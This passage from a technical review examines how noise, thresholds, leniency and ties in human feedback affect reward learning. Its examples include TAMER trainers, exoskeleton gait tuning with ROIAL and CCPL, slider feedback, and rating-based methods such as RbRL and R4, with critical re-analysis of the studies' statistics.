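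To separate these explanations, an analyst could fit a psychometric function with a lapse rate to each person's answers. The fitted threshold would show how good an action must be to earn praise, apart from noise and inattention. A second threshold could account for silence. Each action's value should come from the task's expected reward instead of its rank, because in a ranking the drop to a slightly slower route can count as much as the drop to a failed catch worth −100. Each person sees at most about a thousand actions in twenty minutes, which should be enough for a rough fit if the recordings contain enough actions of middling quality. Since the ten attempts came from five recordings, the analyst could also compare a person's answers when the same action is repeated, as with the repeated clips in the button study.

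One set of parameters per person would still not capture changes during the session. One participant reported tolerating wrong catches at first and later giving "more bad feedback to push it to catch faster". MacGlashan and colleagues studied this kind of deliberate increase in strictness.

### How well people described themselves

After the feedback session, participants used sliders to make an oracle give feedback the way they thought they had. Huang and colleagues then compared the slider settings with the values calculated from the participants' own button presses.

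| Parameter | Rank correlation between slider and behaviour | p |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Strictness | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Delay | −0.15 | 0.49 |

They left out frequency because the slider could not go below one response per action, and five participants said they might have wanted a lower setting.

Participants had a fair idea of how generous they were with praise, but the result for strictness is harder to interpret. In the simulations, lowering strictness lowers the oracle's threshold, so it accepts lower-ranked actions. If the slider worked the same way, participants were reporting a threshold, while the formula measured how well their answers separated good actions from bad ones. The correlation could then be near zero even if people described their own standards perfectly. Huang and colleagues used rank correlations to allow for slight differences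 between the two versions of each parameter, but that only helps if both versions rank people in roughly the same order.

With 22 people, the estimates are also imprecise. The true correlation for strictness could be from about −0.4 to 0.4, and the one for accuracy could be as high as the one for bias. The sliders started at the settings of a perfect oracle, which may have influenced the answers. Seven people had a final delay setting of 0.01 seconds or less, and eight had a final accuracy setting of at least 99%. Some of them may not have moved the slider.

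### What a lenient oracle does to a learner

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of each parameter in Taxi, a standard simulated task in which a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The learning program combined TAMER with Q-learning. They started with a perfect oracle that praised only the best action, changed one parameter at a time, and trained the agent five times for 2,000 episodes at each setting. They did not fit any parameter in this experiment to people.

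Less frequent, slower or less accurate feedback slowed learning, but leniency harmed it more. The agent performed worse as the oracle accepted lower-ranked actions, and it could not learn the task with the most lenient oracles.

The rules of Taxi may explain this. An illegal attempt to pick up or drop off a passenger loses 10 points, while an ordinary move loses 1. When the passenger is some distance away, the four driving directions therefore rank above the other two actions. An oracle that accepts the top four actions praises the taxi for driving in any direction. TAMER learns to predict +1 for each direction, so its predictions don't favor the one that leads to the passenger.

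Adding up praise as reward creates a further problem, because a long detour collects more praise than a short route. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds the trainer's feedback to the game's own reward at every step. One of its games gives +10 for finding a treasure and −1 for each step. A trainer whose feedback averaged +1 would cancel the penalty for wandering.

The simulated oracle may exaggerate the harm because it has no perceptual noise. Suppose the best action has a latent value of 4, the second-best has a value of 3, and the threshold is 2.5. Without noise, both actions always receive praise. With a noise scale of 1, the best receives it 93% of the time and the second-best 69%, so an agent that averages many answers can still find the better action. Averaging stops working once the threshold lies far below both actions' values, as with COACH and a two-button trainer.

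Bias had surprisingly little effect in Taxi. Only the most positively biased oracle, which never punished, significantly hindered learning, although bias made more difference during the first 250 episodes. Huang and colleagues suspect that the small task and long training time made the effect of bias harder to see. Another likely reason is that they simulated positive bias by having the oracle skip some punishments, so the feedback it did give was still correct, and the agent received plenty of it over 2,000 episodes.

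The "biased" oracle has a different bias from the one measured in people. If a perfect oracle skips every punishment, the number of praised actions still equals the number of best actions, and the printed formula gives 0.5, or no bias. A positive score in a person means extra praise for actions the oracle would punish. The participants, who had a slight positive bias, therefore resemble the lenient oracle, which harmed learning, more than the "biased" oracle, which mostly did not. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) likewise warn in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* that people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback can keep a robot from reaching optimal behaviour.

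### Simulated trainers fitted to people

Later studies have fitted simulated trainers to people's answers instead of choosing the parameters by hand. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in a university building to rate simulated robots that assembled nuts or prepared coffee. The robot paused after every 30 actions so that people could rate it on a five-point scale. A neural network then predicted each rating from the task reward, either alone or with the person's questionnaire answers about education, experience with robots, personality and similar traits.

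| Prediction | Reward only | Reward and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 32.6% correct | 55.8% correct |
| Positive or negative, neutral ratings excluded | 79.4% correct | 87.0% correct |

The larger gain on the five-point scale would make sense if people mostly agree on whether behaviour is good but place the threshold between "satisfied" and "very satisfied" differently. But Fang and colleagues split the 4,655 ratings at random, so ratings from the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. The network could then use questionnaire answers to identify individuals and learn their habits. Testing whether the traits predict a new person's feedback would require people whose ratings were not in the training data. The correlations between single traits and feedback were modest. The highest reported was 0.25, between robot experience and feedback accuracy.

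A simulated trainer that predicts people's scores well may still teach poorly. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three matching cards. They fitted a linear formula to each person's scores with two inputs: the number of chosen cards that belonged to the solution and the number of card features that satisfied the rules. Nine people gave significant weight only to the first, seven only to the second, and twenty to both.

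The formulas explained an average of 84% of the variance in each person's scores. This figure is high partly because people gave correct solutions an average of 9.9 and failures 4.2, a difference that alone accounts for more than half of the variance in the pooled scores. Georgiou and colleagues used each formula to score millions of simulated moves and trained a separate network on each formula's scores. The networks found the right cards on 3.2% to 100% of new boards, compared with 1.8% for guessing.

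The difference may come from how hard the partial scores are to learn. The network can compute the number of satisfied features from the three chosen cards, but to compute how many of those cards belong to the solution, it must already have learned the solution. The difference cannot come from disagreement about the best move, because all the strategies that reward progress towards the solution give the solution the highest score. Fitted strictness and noise would not capture this difference, because it concerns what people look at when they judge.

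The formula also gives the same move the same score every time, so these simulated trainers are more consistent than the people they imitate. The simulator in *GUIDE* has the same limitation. It learns to predict one trainer's feedback from ten minutes of training, then replaces the trainer for another ten. Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed relation between situation, action and feedback, though they note that people's criteria often change during training. The simulator therefore keeps scoring by the trainer's earlier standards, even if the trainer would now demand more.

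### Whether fitted parameters carry over

The available buttons can change a trainer's apparent threshold. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people recordings of a robot making salad and let them choose between evaluating it and telling it what to do. People were significantly more likely to evaluate successes and to give instructions after errors. Suppose a trainer with only two buttons would praise 50 recordings and punish 50. If the same trainer could also give instructions, and did so for 40 of the 50 bad recordings, praise would rise from 50% to 83% of the evaluations without any change in standards. An oracle fitted to those evaluations would be too lenient for a robot whose trainers have only the two buttons.

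Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, object more generally that people who teach a robot interactively adapt to its flaws, which hides how they would prefer to teach. They had 34 people watch recordings of two learning robots and describe how they would help. Some judged the robot against the task and others against its earlier performance, and some chose to hold back so that it could learn on its own. These answers are useful for deciding what a simulated trainer should include, but they only describe intentions and provide no feedback data to fit a model to. If the robot will learn from live feedback, the simulation also needs to reproduce how trainers adapt to its flaws.

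*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) simulates a supervisor who steps in once the robot's accumulated errors pass a threshold, which is low for a focused supervisor and higher for a distracted one. The simulation assumes this threshold, but a distracted person might instead have normal standards and sometimes fail to look, which is a lapse. The choice of which parameter to vary matters because a supervisor with a raised threshold responds later to small errors but still catches the most serious ones, while a supervisor who lapses can miss those too.

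A simulated trainer therefore needs checking against people on more than one measure. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares simulated chatbot users with real ones on 4,000 conversations, looking at when they criticise and at the rank correlation of their ratings from 1 to 5. The rank correlation would stay the same if the simulator rated every conversation one point too high, as long as no rating had to go above 5, so the average rating needs a separate check.

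Some learning methods may tolerate an imperfect simulation of human raters. In a study with eight people, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different ratings to clips with similar task rewards. Agents trained on human ratings and agents trained on simulated ratings still performed almost equally well.

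## Ordered labels and ties in tuning exoskeletons and robots

A person wearing a walking exoskeleton can say how a gait feels, but can try only a few dozen gaits in a session, so programs that tune these devices need to learn a lot from each answer. Some do this by building the ordinal threshold model into the learning algorithm. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) did so for Atalante, a motorised frame that moves the legs of people with paraplegia.

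### From comfort labels to a map of gaits

ROIAL (Region of Interest Active Learning) varies step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. Li and colleagues divided these four features into 10, 7, 5 and 5 levels, which gives 1,750 possible gaits. After each gait, the wearer picks one of four labels. "Very bad" means the gait feels unsafe or so uncomfortable that they never want to repeat it. "Bad" means they dislike it but feel safe, "neutral" means they would try it again, and "good" means they would walk with it for a long time. They can also say whether they preferred the gait to the previous one.

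The program gives each gait a latent value and applies the ordinal model with three thresholds, b₁ to b₃, and a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The probability of a label is the difference between the curve's values at the two neighbouring thresholds. Li and colleagues chose the logistic curve because its heavier tails seemed to improve performance. When the two curves are matched as closely as possible, a gait whose latent value is four standard deviations of the normal noise above a threshold gets a label below that threshold 0.1% of the time under the logistic curve and 0.003% under the normal one. A stray label therefore distorts the logistic model's estimates less, and adding a small lapse rate would have a similar effect.

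Thirty labels can't cover 1,750 gaits, so the program assumes that similar gaits have similar values. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values of any set of gaits are jointly normal. The values have mean zero, and the correlation between two of them falls with the distance d between their gaits as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where a larger length scale ℓ makes it fall more slowly. The program multiplies this prior by the probability of every answer so far. The product is not a normal distribution, so the program approximates it with one centred at its peak (the Laplace approximation). To save time, it does this for a random 500 gaits at each step.

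To avoid unpleasant gaits, the program proposes a gait only if

estimate + λ × uncertainty > b₁,

where the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimate. A positive λ gives untested gaits the benefit of the doubt, and a negative λ rules them out sooner. The table shows the effect of a single "very bad" label with made-up settings: a prior standard deviation of 1, a noise scale of 0.2 and b₁ at −1.

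| Distance from the "very bad" gait | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score with λ = 0.45 | Score with λ = −0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gait itself | −1.23 | 0.42 | −1.04 (avoided) | −1.41 (avoided) |
| Half a length scale | −1.08 | 0.60 | −0.81 | −1.35 (avoided) |
| One length scale | −0.74 | 0.84 | −0.37 | −1.12 (avoided) |
| Two length scales | −0.17 | 0.99 | +0.28 | −0.61 |

With the optimistic setting, the program avoids the gait itself but may still try one half a length scale away, even though its best estimate is that the wearer would find that gait very bad too. In Li and colleagues' simulations, lowering λ reduced the number of very bad gaits the program tried. With λ at −0.45, the program predicted labels for the remaining gaits slightly better than a version that could try any gait. They still used +0.45 in the trials with people.

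### Three wearers and 40 gaits each

Three people without disabilities each labelled 40 gaits. The program learned from the first 30 labels and predicted the last 10, and the wearers did not know when the test began. All the test gaits were new. None were predicted to be "very bad", to spare the wearers discomfort, and each of the other labels was predicted for at least two of them.

Li and colleagues compared predicted and actual labels in a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination. Most predictions were right or off by one category, which they take as evidence of a reliable map. But with only four labels, this standard is lenient. If the labels were equally common and unrelated to the predictions, a prediction of "bad" or "neutral" would still be within one category 75% of the time, and a prediction of "good" 50% of the time. The test also included only 30 gaits, and training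 used less than 2% of the possible gaits.

The matrix combines the three wearers' labels, so it does not show whose the program predicted best. The wearers' maps did differ. The next table gives each feature's importance, measured by how much the predictions worsen when the analyst shuffles that feature's values.

| Wearer | Step length | Step duration | Pelvis roll | Pelvis pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
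| Most experienced | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Second most experienced | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| New to exoskeletons | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

All three disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Inexperience may explain why pitch mattered so much to the newcomer, but with only one newcomer, it could just as well be a personal preference.

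### Thresholds and noise set in advance

Li and colleagues fixed every threshold and noise scale before these trials rather than estimating them from the wearers' answers. They mention that a program could choose the values that make the observed answers most probable, but consider this too slow with so many possible gaits.

A program with fixed thresholds models a strict wearer as one who finds every gait worse. This does not change the predicted labels for gaits the wearer has tried. But the prior pulls the estimates for untried gaits back towards zero, so the program overestimates how much a strict wearer will like them and may propose some that the wearer finds very bad. A shift in values also cannot reproduce the labels of a wearer who hardly ever says "neutral", because that wearer's thresholds are spaced differently.

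Li and colleagues expected labels to be noisier than comparisons, because people must remember all earlier gaits to label consistently but only one to make a comparison. In their simulations, noise ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 for labels and from 0.02 to 0.06 for comparisons. After the trials, they listed the high noise in people's labels as a limitation, suggested that experience and the order of the gaits might contribute to it, and proposed a separate study to measure it.

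*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines ROIAL with two related programs in an open-source toolbox. The toolbox also accepts suggestions. If the wearer asks for a faster gait, it records a comparison in which the faster gait was preferred. Tucker and colleagues assign the most noise to labels and the least to comparisons. Suggestions fall in between, because a wearer may ask for a faster gait and then dislike it. The user of the toolbox sets the noise levels by hand.

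Tucker and colleagues also restrict each robot parameter to a grid of discrete values, since people can hardly tell very similar settings apart. They refer to the "just noticeable difference", the psychophysical term for the smallest change a person can detect. This threshold applies to the setting rather than to how much the person likes it, so a wearer may notice that the steps have become longer and still like both gaits equally.

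### When two behaviours seem about equal

A robot that learns from comparisons may ask about two behaviours that a person can't tell apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, traced this problem to a popular way of choosing questions, called volume removal, which looks for the pair of clips whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. They proved that showing the same clip twice is a best possible question by this measure. They proposed maximising information gain instead:

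gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering.

For two identical clips, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half of the candidate reward functions clearly favour one clip and half clearly favour the other, the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can easily give it, so the gain is 1 bit. ROIAL chooses gaits the same way. The second term comes from the model of the person's answers, so a wrong noise scale or indifference interval makes the robot ask worse questions and misread the answers.

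To let people answer "about equal", Bıyık and colleagues used a formula from a 1977 paper on consumer choice. If D is the reward of clip 1 minus that of clip 2,

P(clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − D))

P(clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + D))

P("about equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(clip 1) × P(clip 2).

They call δ the minimum perceivable difference. The third line looks unlike a threshold model, but it equals one minus the first two. The formula therefore describes a difference perceived with logistic noise and two thresholds, at −δ and +δ. Setting δ to zero removes the ties and gives the usual Boltzmann choice. With δ at 1, the probabilities are:

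| Difference in reward | Better clip | "About equal" | Worse clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% (either clip) | 46% | 27% (either clip) |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The name "minimum perceivable difference" is a little misleading. In this model, people state a preference between two equally good clips more than half the time, and they can often detect differences smaller than δ.

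Suppose a person's true δ is 2 and two clips differ in reward by 2. The person answers "about equal" 48% of the time. If a program assumes that δ is 1, the highest tie rate it can predict is 46%, for clips with equal rewards, so after many such answers it would estimate that the clips are equally good.

Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 by hand in their main simulations. In a further simulation, each artificial user had a random δ between 0 and 2, and the program inferred it together with the reward. Learning was slower than when the program was given δ, but faster than with forced choices. Discarding the ties slowed learning in three of four simulated tasks, so the ties were informative.

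They never estimated δ from people. In their user studies, 15 people judged simulated tasks and 12 judged a real robot arm, and everyone had to pick one of the two clips. After each choice, participants said whether they could tell the options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish, and information gain avoided such pairs. An analyst could use these answers to estimate the range of differences that people cannot perceive, but this range would probably be narrower than the indifference interval, because people can see a difference and not care about it.

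### Sliders and a suspiciously large noise scale

With a slider, a person can show how strongly they prefer one behaviour. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the slider runs from −1, a strong preference for one clip, to +1, a strong preference for the other. Without noise, the model places it at

ψ = D / (αG),

and stops it at −1 or +1 if the result falls outside that range. G is the largest difference in reward between any two behaviours, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how soon the person moves the slider to the end. A person with an α of 0.5 gives an extreme answer to any difference of at least half of G. The model then adds normal noise with standard deviation σ and rounds the result to the nearest of 21 positions.

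Rounding makes this an ordinal model with 20 thresholds, spaced evenly by design. If the slider has only three positions (−1, 0 and +1), the thresholds lie at −0.5 and +0.5, and the middle position means "about equal". The model does not account for people who avoid the middle or favour the ends.

The program inferred α separately for each person, along with the reward. Wilde and colleagues chose σ from a pilot with three people, who each answered 30 questions. They tried values from 0.05 to 1, learned a reward from 20 of each person's answers, and kept the value that best predicted the other 10. That value was 0.35, and they used it for everyone in the main studies.

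That is a lot of noise on a scale two units wide. If a person's preference corresponds to a position of 0.35, the model predicts that they will leave the slider in the middle 7% of the time and favour the wrong clip 13% of the time. Wilde and colleagues say that such a high σ suggests the model may be inaccurate, and they propose learning σ during the interaction or replacing the normal noise. A large σ absorbs whatever the rest of the model misses, such as uneven use of the slider or features of the behaviour that people care about but that are missing from the program.

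In the two main studies, 18 and 14 people watched recordings of a robot serving a drink. For each method, the program learned from 10 answers, then predicted 10 further slider answers. The participants also rated the behaviour the program estimated to be best for them. In the table, log-likelihoods closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Study and method | Log-likelihood of 10 new answers | Rating of the learned behaviour (1 to 5) |
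|---|---|---|
| First: three answers, random questions | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| First: slider, random questions | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First: slider, questions chosen by information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| Second: three answers, questions chosen by information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| Second: slider, questions chosen by information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |

The slider led to significantly better predictions, even when Wilde and colleagues tested on a mixture of slider and three-position answers. But if the scores are natural logarithms, giving all 21 positions the same probability would score −30.4. The best two results barely beat that and the other three fall well below it, so the program often gave high probability to the wrong positions. This supports Wilde and colleagues' doubts about their model. In their simulations with a σ of 0.3, where the artificial users followed the model, the slider and the three-answer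 method hardly differed on this measure.

People still liked the learned behaviour, and their ratings did not differ significantly between slider answers and three-answer questions. Finding one good way to serve a drink is less demanding than predicting how far someone will move a slider. Participants found the three-answer questions easier than the slider and, surprisingly, no less expressive.

### Sharing answers across walking speeds

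Exoskeleton wearers may want different assistance at different speeds, but labelling dozens of settings at every speed is tiring. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) tested whether answers given at one speed can help estimate preferences at another. Its program, CCPL, uses a Gaussian process over the settings and the walking conditions, so an answer at 1.25 metres per second also shifts the estimates for 1.00 and 1.50.

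Nine healthy adults took part in two studies, one of ankle assistance and one of elbow assistance. Each study had six participants, and three people took part in both. In the ankle study, each person walked on a treadmill at three speeds and, at each speed, tried 101 settings that varied in the strength and timing of the push. They labelled each setting "unacceptable", "ambiguous" or "acceptable" and compared it with the previous one, with ties allowed. The elbow study used five combinations of load and prior exercise, with 26 trials each.

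The program reads comparisons much as Bıyık and colleagues' does, but with normal noise:

P(A preferred) = Φ((D − ε) / σ)

P(B preferred) = Φ((−D − ε) / σ),

and a tie otherwise. Baek and colleagues fixed ε at 0.15 and σ at 0.20 for everyone, in units where the latent values have a prior standard deviation of 1. If A is better by 0.35, the model expects people to prefer A 84% of the time and to report a tie 15% of the time.

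These three models of the same "about equal" answer make very different predictions for two equally good options:

| Model | Threshold for a tie, in noise standard deviations | Predicted ties | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | about 0.6 | 46% | Set by hand |
| Wilde and colleagues, three-position version | 1.4 | 85% | Threshold from rounding, noise from three pilot participants |
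| Baek and colleagues | 0.75 | 55% | Fixed for everyone |

People's real tie rates may differ between these tasks, but none of these values comes from fitting an indifference interval to each participant's ties. The ankle study alone produced 1,800 comparisons in which people could report a tie, which is probably enough to estimate ε roughly for each person.

ROIAL separates its labels with thresholds, but CCPL converts each label into comparisons. If a person called one setting acceptable and another ambiguous at the same speed, CCPL records a weak preference for the first. This cancels out the person's general strictness, but not a change in strictness partway through. If the person becomes stricter, an early "acceptable" and a late "ambiguous" may refer to equally good settings, in which case CCPL records a preference the person doesn't have.

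The procedure also removed some of the noise that a threshold model is meant to describe. When someone preferred the setting they had given the lower label, the experimenter asked for both answers again until the two were consistent, and Baek and colleagues analysed only the final answers. Noisy perception or an unsteady threshold would produce such conflicts, so a noise scale fitted to these data would probably be too small. The elbow study offers a better check because Baek and colleagues repeated its first setting at the end of each condition. They did so to balance the comparisons, but the resulting 30 pairs of labels could also show whether people's standards had drifted.

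To test how well CCPL learned from few answers, its map of each person's preferences was compared with a reference map fitted to all of that person's answers in the same condition. With five trials per condition, the correlation was 0.720 for the ankle and 0.526 for the elbow, versus 0.644 and 0.476 for a program that learned each speed separately. Separate learning would have needed about eight trials for the ankle and six for the elbow to match CCPL's five-trial results. By 20 trials, CCPL's advantage had shrunk to 0.015 for the ankle and reversed for the elbow. One reason is that the reference maps also came from separate learning, and 20 trials made up most of the 26 in each elbow condition.

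These correlations can't reveal a wrong ε or σ, because the reference maps use the same values. Predicting comparisons outside the training data is a more independent test. After five trials per condition, the geometric mean probability that CCPL gave to people's chosen answers was 44% for the ankle and 37% for the elbow, compared with 33% for guessing equally among the three answers. CCPL predicted better than separate learning in both studies, but for the elbow, a program that ignored the conditions and pooled all the answers did slightly better than CCPL.

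Sharing helps only if preferences change gradually between conditions. They seemed to here, as nearby speeds and loads tended to have more similar maps. When Baek and colleagues simulated users whose preferences in different conditions were unrelated, CCPL did worse than separate learning.

They analysed all the human data afterwards, so nobody has yet worn a device while CCPL chose its settings. In live use, the settings people have already felt may influence their later answers. Baek and colleagues suspect this happened in the ankle study, where strong pushes at the wrong moment may have put people off strong pushes in general. A program with fixed thresholds and one fixed value per setting would treat that reaction as noise or as a stable dislike.

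## Rating classes in reinforcement learning and the cost of a wrong noise level

The exoskeleton programs used thresholds that researchers had fixed in advance. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead calculate the thresholds from each person's ratings. Their method, RbRL, trains simulated robots using a person's ratings of clips one or two seconds long. The person puts each clip into one of several ordered classes, such as "bad", "OK" and "good".

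### Boundaries placed by counting

A neural network predicts a reward for every step the robot takes, and the rewards in a clip add up to its predicted return, R. The program rescales the returns of the rated clips so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

x = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

It then sorts the clips by x and places the class boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the person put there. If Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of class i, the predicted probability of that rating is

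P(class i | x) = exp(−k(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (sum of the same expression over all classes).

The exponent is positive between the two boundaries and negative outside them, so the most probable class is always the one whose interval contains x. The parameter k sets how sharp the boundaries are. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual ratings more probable.

Suppose a person rates ten clips and calls three "bad", five "OK" and two "good". The network predicts returns of 2, 3, 4, 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8, 10 and 12, which rescale to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The first boundary goes halfway between the third and fourth clips, at 0.3, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.7.

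| Rescaled return | Bad / OK / good with k = 30 | Bad / OK / good with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% / 0.2% / 0% | 43% / 35% / 22% |
| 0.2 | 89% / 11% / 0% | 39% / 36% / 25% |
| 0.4 | 11% / 89% / 0.2% | 34% / 36% / 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% / 97% / 1.5% | 32% / 37% / 32% |

Matching the counts doesn't guarantee that the right clips are in each class. If the person called the clip at 0.4 "bad" and the one at 0.2 "OK", the model with k = 30 gives each of those ratings a probability of only 11%. Training then lowers the first clip's return and raises the second's.

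### How k relates to the noise scale

White and colleagues describe k as a parameter for the noisiness of the labels. Dividing the probabilities of two neighbouring classes shows how it works:

ln(P(class i) / P(class i − 1)) = k (Bᵢ₊₁ − Bᵢ₋₁)(x − Bᵢ).

With two classes, the first bracket equals 1, so RbRL is exactly the threshold model with one threshold and logistic noise, and k is the inverse noise scale. With more classes, the sharpness of a boundary also depends on the combined width of the classes on either side, so the same k implies more noise where the classes are narrow. If n classes have equal widths, moving a clip from the bottom to the top of its class changes the log-odds by 2k/n². For k = 30, this change is 15 with two classes but only 0.9 with eight. A researcher who adds classes without raising k therefore assumes a much less reliable rater.

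RbRL's probabilities reflect the order of the classes, so the training loss is larger when the mismatch is larger. In the example with k = 30, the loss for a clip at 0 is 6.3 if the person called it "OK" and 21 if they called it "good". *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) nevertheless criticises the loss for ignoring the order, and adds a version that predicts the ratings as numbers.

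### Boundaries that depend on the other clips

Counting adapts the boundaries to each person. If a stricter person calls six of the ten clips "bad", the first boundary moves up to 0.525 even though the predicted returns are unchanged. This solves the problem that fixed thresholds caused for strict exoskeleton wearers.

But the boundaries and the scale also depend on which clips the program processes together. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which replaces the human rater with an AI model that can interpret images, describes matching the counts within each batch. Suppose the best clip in the example has a predicted return of 32 instead of 12. Rescaling then puts the other nine clips between 0 and 0.27, with boundaries at 0.10 and 0.23. The clip with a return of 7 is still in the middle of the "OK" class,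 but with k = 30 the model's probability for that rating drops from 97% to 56%. Because k applies to the rescaled returns, one extreme clip makes the program treat every rating as noisier.

Noise also shifts the estimated boundaries. Suppose the clips' latent values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a person with a noise scale of 1 says "good" when their impression exceeds 1. Only 16% of clips have a latent value above 1, but noise raises the share of "good" answers to 24%. Even if the network predicts every latent value perfectly, setting the boundary by counting "good" answers puts it at 0.71 instead of 1.

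As with CCPL, a change in the person's standards partway through rating can look like a difference between clips, because the same boundaries apply to every clip. White and colleagues call inconsistency over time an open problem and suggest measuring it, but they did not do so.

### Trials with people

In the main user study, 20 non-experts each trained a robot twice, once with ratings and once by choosing the better of two clips, in random order. Seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. They had 30 minutes for each method, and the ratings had only two classes, "good" and "bad".

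People gave an average of 14.0 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Ratings also worked consistently better for the three best participants in the running and swimming tasks, but this is weak evidence because White and colleagues selected those participants by their results. On the questionnaire, participants found ratings less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

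This study supports ratings as a quick way to collect feedback, but provides little evidence about the boundary model. Two classes have only one boundary between them, and an advantage for ratings in the same half hour may come from having 60% more answers. White and colleagues did not repeat clips to measure noise, and did not fit k to anyone's ratings.

One of the researchers rated the running robot using two to eight classes, with three training runs for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues think that people struggle to attach a meaning to as many as eight classes. But simulated raters, which applied evenly spaced boundaries to the true return without error, also produced worse results with more classes in one of two tasks. Confusion cannot explain that result, so the formula may be partly responsible, since it separates neighbouring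 classes less sharply as their number grows.

### Why a very small k can still work

*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) tests values of k from 0.1 to 10 and different ways of placing the boundaries, and recommends a k near 1. The paper presents the study as work in progress and uses only simulated raters, so the recommendation is not an estimate of human noise.

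In the ten-clip example, a k of 1 means that the model never gives any rating a probability above 43%. As a description of people this seems far too pessimistic. It can still train a good reward model, because training changes a clip's predicted return in proportion to

2k × (midpoint of the class the person chose − average midpoint the model expects).

For a clip rated "bad", whose class has its midpoint at 0.15, the bracket has these values:

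| Rescaled return of the clip | k = 30 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0 | −0.001 | −0.27 |

With k = 30, the program stops pushing the clip's score down once it is well inside the "bad" class, but with k = 1 it keeps pushing almost equally hard wherever the score is. RbRL then almost treats the ratings as numbers, scoring each class at its midpoint. If a small k is best, the boundaries contribute much less than the formula suggests.

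### Keeping only the order

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduced R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning) in 2026, a method that uses no boundaries between classes. At each training step, the program picks one clip at random from each class and ranks the clips from lowest to highest predicted return. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its class number. If the person put three clips in classes 1, 2 and 0, and the program ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

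Ordinary ranks stay constant until two clips swap places, so they give the network no indication of how to improve. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change gradually with the predicted returns. It repeats the draw 64 times per update and averages the results.

The reward functions that minimize the loss are provably exactly those that place every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. The person's own reward function is among them, and no method can narrow the set further without more assumptions. The proof requires that the person sorts the clips without error, that the network can represent the person's reward function, and that the soft ranks equal the true ranks. A second proof allows small errors in the ranks.

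The guarantee concerns only order, and it does not determine which of two clips in the same class is better. A reward function that gives three clips returns of 1, 2 and 3 satisfies it as well as one that gives them returns of 1, 2 and 300, although the two would lead to different decisions about a gamble.

The analysis of R4 also covers noisy ratings. With noise, the loss for a clip is lowest when its rank equals its average rating, so the order is correct if better clips receive higher ratings on average. Noise around fixed thresholds meets this condition, for the same reason that TAMER can rank actions without knowing the threshold, but a threshold that rises during the session can violate it. The analysis leaves out the effect of drawing one clip from each observed class, which matters when a class is almost empty. The only clip in a class is included in every draw, so with six classes,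 a single mistaken rating could account for a sixth of the terms in the loss.

### Eight people with their own scales

Eight people rated recordings of simulated robots for R4. Seven rated a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged robot hopping forward. They chose their own number of classes, could add a lower or higher class when a clip fell outside their scale, and could skip clips. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some people put only one clip into a class.

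R4's developers then used both R4 and RbRL to train separate reward models for each person from 100 of that person's ratings. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the final score on the task's own reward.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopping | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.006 |

The reported statistics for the reaching task fit about five results per method rather than seven, so the exact p-value is uncertain. The difference is still large in both tasks.

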